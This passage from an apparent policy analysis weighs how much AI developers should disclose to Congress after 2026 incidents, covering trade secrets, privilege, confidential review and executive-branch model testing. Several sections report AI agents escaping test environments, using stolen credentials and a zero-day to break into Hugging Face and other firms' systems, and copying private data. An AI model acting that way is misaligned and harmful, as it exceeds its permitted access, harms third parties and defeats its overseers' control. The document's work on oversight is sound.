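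They were less flexible about publication. Casar complained to OpenAI that access for investigators "is not public release". But the argument against companies judging themselves requires only that someone independent sees the evidence, and a committee can receive logs in confidence. Publication needs a separate justification, such as letting other developers learn from the failure. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gave that reason in July, saying that OpenAI should share far more "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

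### Outsiders who never accepted the risk

Public Citizen and its co-signers put more weight on who is harmed. OpenAI decided what its models could do, how to test them, what goals to give them and which safeguards to leave on. Neither Hugging Face nor the Modal customer whose application the agents took over had any say in these decisions. When one party takes a risk that may harm others, those others are entitled to some say in how much risk is acceptable. In a democracy, people who are too numerous or scattered to negotiate for themselves get that say through elected representatives. Congress can represent them on this only if it knows what the risk is.

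This argument gives Congress the most distinctive role of the first three. An auditor can estimate how likely a model is to break out of a test environment, but has no authority to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Branch called this the "democratic question" of who decides when increasingly autonomous systems are safe enough to use. An agency could make those decisions day to day, but only within limits that Congress had set.

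The people at risk also need things that Congress cannot easily supply. A company whose systems an agent has entered needs a prompt warning so that it can change its passwords and look for damage. A confidential briefing to a committee would not help it. A law requiring developers to notify victims would help more directly, and a lawsuit might too. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Republican Josh Hawley asked why AI developers should not be liable under the ordinary rule that "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in a California court the day before the hearing. The group did not seek damages, but asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the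 suit "completely without merit".

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents, and a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But victims can sue only if they know they were harmed, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until the company told them. Near misses don't lead to lawsuits either. When the maintainer in the British test refused an agent's malicious code, for example, no one would have had an injury to sue over. Yet near misses can be the best evidence of how often serious harm is likely. Outsiders will generally learn of them only if a developer or tester reports them, so the members had good reason to ask how often models had crossed their permitted limits.

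Public reports could meet some of this need without a special channel to Congress. Republican Katie Britt, Democrat Brian Schatz and other senators compared system cards to nutrition labels in a letter released by Britt's office. They urged companies to keep monitoring their models and to publish new developments affecting users' safety and security, so that outside evaluators, governments and consumers could judge the risks. Figures on the frequency and severity of incidents would matter more than logs for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and developers could publish many of those figures without revealing how an attack worked. Congress would need its own channel mainly for details too dangerous to publish.

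### Models that change faster than the law

The three arguments so far could all support a single investigation. The case for continuing disclosure depends on timing. Congress usually takes months or years to pass a law, while developers release new models several times a year. If members start gathering information only after a failure, they will write a law for models that companies have already replaced. Congress therefore needs to receive information regularly, before it knows exactly what law it wants.

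In December 2024, a House task force on AI published a unanimous, bipartisan report with more than 80 recommendations. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat on the task force, wrote six months later that its members had not discussed general-purpose AI agents because "they weren't really a thing yet". By then agents were on sale, and in *AI isn't just standing by. It's doing things*, Lieu described having one find the newspaper's address for opinion articles, write the covering email and submit the piece. The Hugging Face intrusion came 19 months after the task force reported. If developers had been briefing Congress on what they were building, the task force might at least have considered agents.

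Many in Congress accept that speed matters. Members of both parties voiced similar worries at a hearing on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025. Afterwards, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) commented that for Congress, moving too slowly "could be the same as not moving at all". Public Citizen and its co-signers wrote of a "narrowing window" to act before a worse disaster. Lieu wanted Congress to turn the task force into a House select committee, a specialised panel with its own staff and the power to put witnesses under oath. Late in 2026, Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposed a committee drawn from both chambers to focus mainly on the automation of AI research.

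Late information, however, has probably not been the main cause of delay. Congress had the task force's recommendations in December 2024, and in June 2025 Lieu was still urging it to act on them. The Public Citizen letter itself complained that Congress had been slow to set up a national framework despite years of warnings from experts and AI companies. Members who did not act on earlier warnings may not act on a quarterly briefing either. One could also argue that, because legislation is slow, Congress should instead give an agency the power to update technical rules. In that case, current information should go mainly to the agency, and Congress should receive enough to judge whether the agency's powers still fit the technology.

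Members can also use timely information without passing a law. They can hold a hearing, question a company publicly before a release, or ask it to wait. On October 31, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI to keep its pause on models in place until independent oversight existed. Members could make that request only because they knew about the pause while it was still in force. The August 10 letter to OpenAI included a question about whether the next model belonged to the same family as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. A truthful answer would have been far more useful before release than a few months later.

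For these purposes, short summaries are better than logs. Three METR investigators, with AI agents doing most of the reading, took until late August to report on activity between June 26 and July 13. A committee deciding whether to raise questions about a forthcoming model would be better served by a few pages on the model's test results, any serious incidents, and changes in its safeguards since the previous version. The committee could ask for logs if something looked wrong.

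### Checking how the executive uses its powers

The fifth argument is that a legislature that delegates its powers must be able to see how they are used. The letter from Rep. Casar's office cited press reports that OpenAI was about to preview its next model to the White House. The executive branch can see such models early, and it can also restrict them, partly under powers that Congress gave it. Export controls are the leading example. Congress authorised them by statute, and the executive has begun applying them to AI models. To decide whether to keep, narrow or extend that authority, Congress needs to know why the executive acted and what evidence it had.

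In an August 3 letter to senior officials, five Democratic senators argued that when the executive uses authority delegated by Congress, it must keep Congress "fully apprised of its actions and procedures" (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026). The letter described how the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department gave no public reason at first. Officials later described the problem as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days before the department lifted the last of the controls.

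In June, a bipartisan group of House members wanted to know why the administration had restricted Anthropic and whether the company's rivals should expect the same, Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. They called the order a significant new use of export controls. The administration has since drawn up a framework for evaluating leading models, but according to the Center for AI Safety, it is not releasing it publicly.

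No other body seems able to replace Congress in this role. An executive agency would be reviewing decisions made by its own colleagues or superiors. A developer's auditor has no authority over the Commerce Department, and the public cannot see classified evidence. A court could decide whether an order was lawful, but not whether Congress was wise to grant the power. The court could also act only if a developer sued, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate.

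The argument applies less to what developers must disclose. The senators addressed their questions to officials, who hold most of the records of their own decisions. A developer's records would be a useful check on those records. For instance, the senators asked about changes to models that officials had required, "formally or informally", and how the administration records such demands. If an official made a demand by telephone and wrote nothing down, the developer's notes might be the only evidence of it. Congress could also compare what a developer had told the government about a weakness with the restriction that followed.

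The argument from congressional oversight calls for different records than the other arguments do. Congress would want letters, meeting notes and the test result that prompted an order, but would have little use for thousands of transcripts. The senators suggested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. This kind of oversight would not always lead to tighter control of AI. The senators worried about security, but they also worried that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Members who learned more about the June order might conclude that the government had been too strict.

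### The Brennan Center's proposal for an inquiry

On September 29, the day before Hawley's hearing, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026). Toh argued that the government should evaluate "systemic failures" and do so with regulation in mind. Both recommendations affect what Congress would need from developers.

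An inquiry into systemic failures looks for weaknesses that several organisations share, whereas much of the August 10 letters concerned individual companies' faults. Such an inquiry could start with the fact that OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute all switched off or left out safeguards when they tested their models' hacking ability. It could also examine the contractor Irregular, which ran tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic in which models unexpectedly reached the internet. Someone reading only one company's disclosures could easily take either fact for a local mistake. To see the pattern, an investigator needs comparable records from several companies and their contractors. A committee with subpoena power or an agency with similar powers could obtain them, but an auditor working for a single developer could not.

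The second part, a focus on regulation, would help keep the inquiry within Congress's legal authority, since a congressional investigation must serve a legislative purpose. It would also help a committee decide which records it needs. The August 10 letters already contain suitable questions, each of which points to a rule that Congress might consider.

| Subject | What the members asked | Rule that the answers could inform |
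|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Had anyone warned the company, and when must staff tell leaders, victims or the government? | Deadlines for reporting incidents inside and outside a company |
| Contractors | Did Anthropic check Irregular's test environment, and how did Irregular monitor it? | Security standards for test environments |
| Safeguards during tests | What safety training, tools and network access did the models have? | Conditions for testing models with safeguards off |
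| Internal use | How often did models in internal use go outside their permitted limits? | Oversight of models before release |
| Software flaws | Did the company report the flaws that its models found, and are other users still exposed? | A duty to report such flaws to software makers |

A committee could answer most of these questions from incident records, contracts and staff interviews. It would need logs mainly where accounts conflict, such as when a contractor and a developer disagree about what the models were told. Branch identified another gap where logs would help, the days between the end of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

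A single inquiry would answer the question about internal use less well than the others. A count for the past year would give Congress a baseline. To learn whether the number was rising or falling as models became more capable, members would have to ask for it regularly, and every developer would have to count the same way.

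## The case for limiting what developers must hand over

The best general argument for limiting what developers must hand over is that nobody can take back a secret once it is out, whereas a committee that gets a record late can usually still make some use of it. This argument is much stronger for some records than for others. A competitor would learn very little from a yearly count of how often models exceeded their limits, but a competitor or a hostile government could learn a great deal from the logs behind that count.

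### What rivals and attackers could learn

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An agent's logs can contain several, such as how the developer words its instructions, which tools it gives the model, and how the model works through a hard problem. Rivals could copy these methods or train their own models on the logs, since a model can learn a good deal from a stronger model's outputs. If the model is unreleased, as the main one in the Hugging Face intrusion was, rivals would have few other ways to see what it can do.

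A demand sent to a contractor could expose several developers at once. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026) reported that Meta disclosed a breach by one of its models on August 5, and that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used the contractor Irregular to test their models. A committee that subpoenaed Irregular's records might hold confidential material from three competitors, which would then depend on the committee to keep it secure.

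Disclosing the details of an attack poses a different risk, because a full log is close to a set of instructions for repeating it. OpenAI's agents, for example, combined stolen credentials with a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Everyone who runs the same software is at risk until the maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix. The harm would fall mainly on outsiders, the people advocates of disclosure most want to protect.

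Some of the data in the logs belongs to third parties. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded another company's user data in bulk, and OpenAI's agents copied private code from Hugging Face. Publishing the complete logs, as requested in the August 10 letters, could expose these victims a second time, and the developer cannot consent on their behalf.

One safeguard is to let the developer remove non-public information before outsiders publish, as OpenAI could with METR's report. This protects secrets reasonably well, but it also lets the developer decide what counts as a secret.

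### Lawsuits, cost and competition with China

Incident records can help someone sue or prosecute the company that wrote them. The Next Web reported that by August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve every record of the intrusion. Individual employees can invoke the right against self-incrimination, but according to the Congressional Research Service, that right does not protect the contents of business records written voluntarily. It protects only the act of handing them over, and only when that act would itself confirm something incriminating, such as that the records exist.

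If an employee refuses to testify, a committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to ask a court for an immunity order. The witness must then testify, but prosecutors cannot use the testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness except in a case of perjury or contempt. A hasty grant of immunity could therefore spoil a later prosecution. The Attorney General must get at least ten days' notice and can ask for a further delay of 20 days.

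Engineers may write less down if they expect every frank note to reach a plaintiff, and companies may put lawyers in charge of reviews that engineers ought to lead. Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* advises companies to have their lawyers hire and direct outside forensic experts, because this strengthens later claims of privilege. The risk to candour is a better argument for limiting disclosure than a company's wish to avoid paying for harm it caused, which is a poor reason to keep Congress uninformed. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. A comparable rule for AI incident reports would protect candour without keeping the facts from Congress.

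Disclosure also takes staff time, because someone has to read the records and remove passwords, personal data and details of unpatched flaws. At one minute each, the 70,000 messages and files that METR received would take one person almost 1,170 hours to review, or about 29 working weeks. The reviewers would need to understand the attack, so they would probably be the same people who are trying to prevent the next one. A committee can greatly reduce this work by asking for less. For instance, it could ask Anthropic for the six test runs involved in the first three incidents instead of everything the company reviewed.

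Speaker Mike Johnson has been one of the most prominent advocates of restraint, citing competition with China. He said on television in September that the country needed guardrails but must not lose "our edge in the global competition on this with China", according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026). He called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the developers to know the details, and wanted company leaders to take responsibility for safety. He had earlier called for safeguards "without smothering the whole marketplace with red tape", MeriTalk reported.

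On September 29 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), Johnson summarised it as "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review". He promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) noted that he did not promise legislation.

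Johnson was arguing mainly against a moratorium and hurried rules, so his argument applies only partly to disclosure. Handing over records of a past incident need not delay a company's next model by much. OpenAI, for instance, chose to pause training in response to its agents' escapes. The risk of theft is a better reason for caution, since a foreign government might find a congressional office easier to break into than a developer. Johnson's point about expertise supports having specialists read the logs first. But he also said that much of Congress's work on AI from 2024 was already obsolete, which is a reason for Congress to get information more often.

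### The House Judiciary Committee's demands on AI companies

Another worry is that a committee will use companies' records for partisan ends. The House Judiciary Committee's inquiries under its Republican chair, Jim Jordan, give some evidence about this.

In late February 2025 Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X. He wanted their communications with foreign governments about censorship laws and orders, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025). On March 13 he wrote to 16 companies that work with AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked for five years of records on whether the Biden administration had pressed them to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas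 tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. Engadget called these requests subpoenas, but the committee lists them under *Letters*, and the companies could legally have declined a letter.

OpenAI received a subpoena from House Judiciary Chair Jim Jordan on November 5, 2025. It covered the company's communications with foreign governments about content moderation, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that Jordan was concerned that rules in the European Union, Britain and Brazil might limit what Americans could say on AI platforms.

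By March 2026 the committee had subpoenaed ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI. In *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), the committee announced that companies had produced thousands of internal documents and communications. It also told the companies that the subpoenas were "continuing in nature", so they had to preserve and hand over later messages too. On April 1 it released a staff report on Brazil with what it called "new evidence" (*Press Releases*).

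These inquiries give the partisan worry some support. Jordan's March 2025 letters concerned dealings with the other party's administration, and the committee listed them under the heading "Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure", which presupposes that there was such pressure. The majority's staff then chose which documents from the foreign-censorship inquiry to publish. The letters also asked about conversations between developers and the government over faults in their models, which is the most worrying part for AI safety. A developer that speaks frankly to one administration could have to explain those conversations to a hostile committee a few years later, and it might decide to say less.

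But the subpoenas mostly covered correspondence with governments, not agents' logs or the inner workings of models, so a law protecting technical secrets from Congress would not have blocked them. Congress can also legislate on foreign rules that affect American speech, whatever the chair's motives. The record supports making requests narrow and letting both parties see the results more than it supports exempting AI developers from inquiry.

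A developer would get little help from the courts, which do not examine members' motives. It could argue that an inquiry violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its views, and a court would weigh Congress's need for the information against the developer's interests. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never struck down a congressional subpoena on First Amendment grounds. Politics may restrain a committee chair more than law does, because majorities change and a party that expects to lose its own has more reason to want safeguards.

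### Why trade secrecy is not a defence

Each of these concerns may persuade a committee to ask for less, but a developer that receives a valid subpoena needs a legal ground for refusing. The Constitution provides a few, and Congress has occasionally limited its own access by statute. Trade-secret law lets an owner sue someone who steals or wrongly reveals a secret, but it does not excuse the owner from producing evidence. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge can order a company to produce a secret and restrict who may read it. No judge supervises a committee, so the company must negotiate for similar protection.

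Legal writers generally agree that Congress can obtain trade secrets. Louis Fisher, a scholar of the separation of powers, wrote that legislative needs can override the wish to protect them. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos.' Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) warned companies that in many cases even trade secrets "are not immune from disclosure to congressional investigators".

The leading court decisions concern secrets that a company had already given to a federal agency. In 1975 John Moss, who chaired a House subcommittee, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for figures on companies' natural gas reserves, making clear that he was writing as chair and not as an individual member. The FTC agreed but warned him that several companies considered the figures "competitively very sensitive" and possibly trade secrets. One of them sued to stop the handover and lost (*Ashland Oil,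 Inc. v. FTC*).

The federal appeals court in Washington considered the same question in 1980, when insulation makers wanted extra protection for documents that the FTC had subpoenaed. Judge Tamm wrote that the FTC could not deny Congress access to trade secrets, because giving them to Congress is not a public disclosure. Courts had to presume that committees would act "responsibly and with due regard for the rights of affected parties". The companies argued that a secret loses value as soon as it leaves its owner's exclusive control, and that this amounted to a taking of their property, but Tamm dismissed the argument as speculation.

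He left open the slim possibility, suggested by earlier decisions, that a court might stop an agency from delivering documents if it was "evident" that the person asking meant to reveal trade secrets without good cause. A developer would find this very hard to prove in advance. Notice is more useful in practice, because it gives a company time to at least ask the committee for safeguards. The court would not make the FTC delay a handover to give notice, but the agency had promised as much warning as it could reasonably give, and in the past it had nearly always managed ten days.

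These cases did not involve a subpoena sent directly to a company, but the Congressional Research Service reads them to mean that private parties, like agencies, cannot use a law against public disclosure to withhold documents from Congress.

### The Trade Secrets Act and the Freedom of Information Act

Companies and officials often cite two statutes when they resist a request, but neither does what they want.

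The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business secrets they learn through their work, unless another law authorises it. It also covers some people outside government, such as private-sector staff on assignment to an agency. It does not stop a developer from revealing its own secrets, so a developer cannot cite it as a reason to refuse. Officials have cited it when declining to give companies' secrets to Congress, but the Congressional Research Service found nothing in the legislative history to suggest that Congress meant the Act to apply to itself or its staff. On this reading, the Act does not keep developers' secrets from a committee or punish a committee employee who leaks them.

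The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets members of the public request records from federal agencies. It exempts trade secrets, so a rival could not normally use it to obtain a developer's test results from an agency. But section 552(d) provides that the Act "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", so an agency cannot cite that exemption to refuse a committee's request.

The law is less settled for individual members. In *Murphy v. Department of the Army* (1979), the appeals court in Washington held that section 552(d) also applies to individual members acting in their official capacity. The Justice Department has long disagreed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2023) explains. In a 2019 opinion, the Justice Department advised that only committees, subcommittees and their chairs are entitled to the usual process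 of negotiating over records, though agencies could give other members' requests "sympathetic consideration". A minority member who asked the Commerce Department for its file on an AI model could cite *Murphy*, but the department would probably cite the 2019 opinion.

Developers also have some protection because the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) does not apply to Congress, so a rival cannot use it to demand records from a committee. But if the committee sends a log to an agency for technical advice, the agency's copy may be open to request. The courts treat such a copy as Congress's record only if Congress showed "a clear intent to control the document". A committee should therefore put its conditions in writing when it sends the log. FOIA's exemption for trade secrets might still protect the agency's copy, but someone could sue to test that.

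### If a member of Congress publishes a secret

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause provides that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. The protection is absolute for legislative acts. The House's published precedents list committee hearings and reports, and investigations, as protected acts.

On the night of June 29, 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a meeting of his subcommittee on buildings and grounds, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and put all 47 volumes in the public record. According to the U.S. Supreme Court opinion, press reports some weeks later said he had arranged for Beacon Press to publish them. The Court held that nobody could question him about the subcommittee meeting. It extended the same protection to his aides by five votes to four, as First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gravel v.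 United States (1972)* recounts, but did not protect the deal with the publisher.

A later case involved Senator William Proxmire, who ridiculed a scientist's research in a Senate speech, then repeated the criticism in a press release and a newsletter. The scientist sued for libel, as Oxford University Press's *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* describes. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause did not protect the press release or the newsletter, because informing the public in this way was not part of making law.

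The Speech or Debate Clause would protect a member of Congress from being sued for reading an agent's attack commands aloud at a hearing, even if the software's maker had not yet fixed the flaw they exploit. A member who posted the same commands on social media might be sued, but the developer would have to show that the post broke some law, and by then attackers would have copied the commands. The House or Senate can discipline its own members in either case, since the clause only bars questioning elsewhere.

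### Claims of privilege

Developers are likely to claim attorney-client privilege for at least part of an incident review. The Supreme Court has left some doubt about whether such claims bind Congress, and committees usually decide them case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service, a committee may consider the document's relevance, whether it can get the information elsewhere, whether a court would accept the claim, and how cooperative the witness has been. Two House committees, Natural Resources and Science, leave the decision to the chair, and members can appeal to the full committee.

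Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and a lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. A developer might withhold a lawyer's memo on whether the company was negligent, but a committee could still ask its engineers when they saw the first alert. Factual answers of this kind would address many of the questions in the August 10 letters.

Few of these disputes reach court. Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* advises that it "seldom makes sense to litigate" and suggests offering the committee alternatives such as written answers, a smaller set of documents, or a private reading of trade secrets. A company that has already cooperated on most of a request is in a better position to ask for such an alternative.

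### How a committee could sort an incident log

Suppose an agent in a closed test finds an unpatched flaw in a widely used program and reaches the internet. It logs in to another company's server with a stolen password and copies part of a customer database. Staff notice four days later. The example is invented, but it combines features of the 2026 intrusions. The developer's records might divide up like this.

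| Part of the record | What to do with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the escape, first alert, shutdown and warning to the victim | Publish | They show how slow detection was and reveal no technique |
| What the instructions told the model about its environment | Publish, without real companies' names or live test questions | Readers need this to judge the developer's explanation |
| Which safeguards were off | Publish a general description; show the settings to a committee in private | Exact settings could help someone get around them |
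| The model's written reasoning | Show to a committee in private; publish excerpts | Rivals could use it, but it may show whether the model noticed that its target was real |
| Staff messages about whether to stop the test | Show to a committee in private | They bear on negligence, but may name junior staff or contain legal advice |
| Commands that exploit the flaw | Withhold until a fix is available; tell the committee now that the flaw exists | Attackers could reuse them at once |
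| The stolen password and the customer data | Give details to the owners and remove from every other copy; report the type and amount | Congress does not need them to write a law |

Under this division, Congress would learn the facts most useful for legislation almost immediately. Legislators have little use for most of the dangerous material. The model's reasoning is the hardest part to classify, because it is valuable to competitors and is also important evidence about what went wrong.

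Material that a developer withholds until a flaw is fixed also needs a deadline for disclosure. Otherwise a slow software maker could keep the committee waiting indefinitely, which might suit the developer. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw, and the committee could start from a similar limit. It could also ask for proof of when the developer reported the flaw.

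The developer would have to sort the records first, because only its staff know what the records contain. They would be tempted to label embarrassing passages as dangerous. To discourage this, the committee could require a list of every withheld passage and the reason it was withheld, and have its own technical expert check a sample of the entries against the original passages.

### Ways to disclose in confidence

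Committees and companies use several methods to share sensitive records without publishing them. Classification is usually not available for a developer's own logs, because under the current executive order it covers only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls.

The simplest method is a confidentiality agreement, in which the committee promises in writing to limit who reads the records and what it publishes. In the House, such a promise conflicts with the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Affecting Committees* explains that committee records belong to the House and that all its members may see them, apart from some ethics records. The chair cannot waive that right for other members, and the Speech or Debate Clause would probably defeat a lawsuit over anything a member revealed in a hearing. Members' access to the records does offer some protection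 against partisan misuse, because the minority can check whether the majority has quoted a document fairly.

Congress could write the terms of disclosure into law. The U.S. Code's *Congressional Access to Energy Information; Disclosure by Congress* requires a federal energy office to give committees any energy information they ask for. The committee then owns the information and may share it only as its own rules, the rules of its chamber and other laws allow. A similar statute for AI incident records would last longer than a committee chair's promise, but Congress would still have to police itself.

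In a closed session, members question witnesses without the public or the press present. Committees can receive tax returns that identify a taxpayer only in closed session unless the taxpayer consents, and most committees also need a resolution of their chamber to see individual returns. Behind closed doors, an engineer can explain an attack in detail, and members can ask follow-up questions that would be unsafe to ask in public. But outside experts cannot hear the answers and correct them. Members may also leave with different accounts of what they heard, and the public has no transcript to check.

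Redaction means blacking out the sensitive passages and handing over the rest. It suits passwords and customer data, which are easy to recognise and rarely needed by Congress. It works less well for a model's reasoning, where sensitive details may be spread across many pages. A skilled reader can sometimes work out a missing step from the text around it, and heavy redaction can make a log useless as evidence.

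Under supervised reading, the committee's staff read the full records in a secure room and take no copies away. This is probably the best protection against theft, because the company keeps control of the only copy, but it is slow. METR's investigators needed AI agents to read most of OpenAI's transcripts, and a committee employee with a notepad might get through a few dozen. The company would have to provide search tools, and perhaps an AI model to help with the reading. If the company owns the room and the computers, it can also see which passages interest the staff most.

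## The case for review by the executive branch, and Congress's objections

A federal agency could avoid many of the problems of sending logs to a committee. It can hire engineers with security clearances, test the model directly, and restrict a dangerous release within hours. The Trump administration began to build such a process in June 2026 but has not published its rules. Critics of the process in Congress mostly accept that the government should examine leading models, but they object that they cannot judge the process without reading its rules.

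### Why an agency might do better than a committee

Answering some questions about an incident requires access to the model as well as the logs, as Anthropic found when it reran its own test. A congressional committee would struggle to rerun a test, but the Commerce Department has a centre for such testing, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute thinks the government can get what it needs this way without the power to compel companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less positive about the early agreements, which left out some leading developers and did not provide for public reporting of results.

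Some of this work needs secrecy. If the government published its test of hacking ability, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and a hostile state could see which abilities American officials fear most.

Developers also have more legal protection when they give secrets to an agency, because the Trade Secrets Act covers agency employees but probably not congressional staff. But the Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

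Executive review can also be faster. If someone finds a dangerous weakness in a model already on sale, an official with legal authority can act the same day. A congressional committee may need months to obtain a document if its request is refused, and it cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

These are good reasons to let an agency do the testing but weaker reasons to hide the rules it follows. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports this distinction from Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. He accepted that the government might need to classify its benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

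### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the government's electronic intelligence work, uses the test results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask for that decision while a model is in development, give the government early access, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model next.

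The government has access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. Because those partners receive the model first, the public may wait longer than 30 days. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days for review, according to Mondaq. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as scaffolding for a mandatory system of review, which the order does not authorise. It argues that a government that can measure when a model has become dangerous has a firmer basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order on AI provided. That may be right, but a measurement is useful only if it leads to action, and the order does not provide for what happens when the government objects to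 the results.

The order leaves other gaps. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that it did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money, and that dangerous models could go undetected if developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. The Hugging Face intrusion shows another gap, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so the 30-day period before release would never have begun. OpenAI could have asked for an assessment anyway, but the order did not require it to.

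CAISSI has a smaller role than its history might suggest. An intelligence agency makes the central decision, and the order does not name CAISSI. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through the head of CAISSI's parent institute, but the department has no other role. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says the centre plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but does not specify what it does.

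### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

The administration was restricting models well before it had finished the framework, although it had not presented itself as a regulator. In a social media post, the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models and warned that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation (quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, 2026).

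On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department issued the ban on foreign users that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the government's records, states that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States and that the company had ninety minutes to comply. It alleges that the government had never before used this export-control power to control access to an AI model.

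Two weeks of private negotiation followed. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners, whose names and selection criteria remain secret. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed this limit to pressure from the administration. On June 30 the department lifted its remaining controls on both Anthropic models, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9.

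Supporters of executive review can point to two actions that no committee could have taken. The department acted on a suspected weakness within a day of deciding to, and *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned. But the order, which was aimed at foreigners, also cut off every American customer, and the department would probably have learned that it would do so from a short conversation with Anthropic beforehand. The official explanation, that there was a narrow way around the model's safeguards, came only later and without the underlying evidence, so outsiders still cannot tell whether it justified withdrawing two products.

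The GPT-5.6 case is harder to assess because OpenAI accepted the limit without any public order. Two days after the models' general release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a few of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The break-in shows that a check on the public version of a model may reveal little about how the developer uses it internally. The government's review did not necessarily fail, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for its test and most of the agents ran on a different model.

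#### Whether the process is really voluntary

By June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had concluded that a supposedly voluntary testing program was "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached much the same view. Their reasoning is that a developer that has watched the government take a rival's best product off the market in an afternoon has a strong incentive to cooperate, whatever the order calls the program.

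This matters to Congress because the power to license products normally comes from a statute. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that to create a mandatory permit system lawfully, the administration would have had to rely on an existing law, which the order did not do, or persuade Congress to pass a new one. Export-control law does give the Commerce Department some power over models. But if developers submit to review mainly because they fear an export order, officials have in effect turned a power over exports into a power over domestic releases. Members could decide that this is sensible and write it into law, or that it goes too far. Either way, they need to know what officials have asked developers to do and what officials said would happen to those that refused.

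### What is known of the framework

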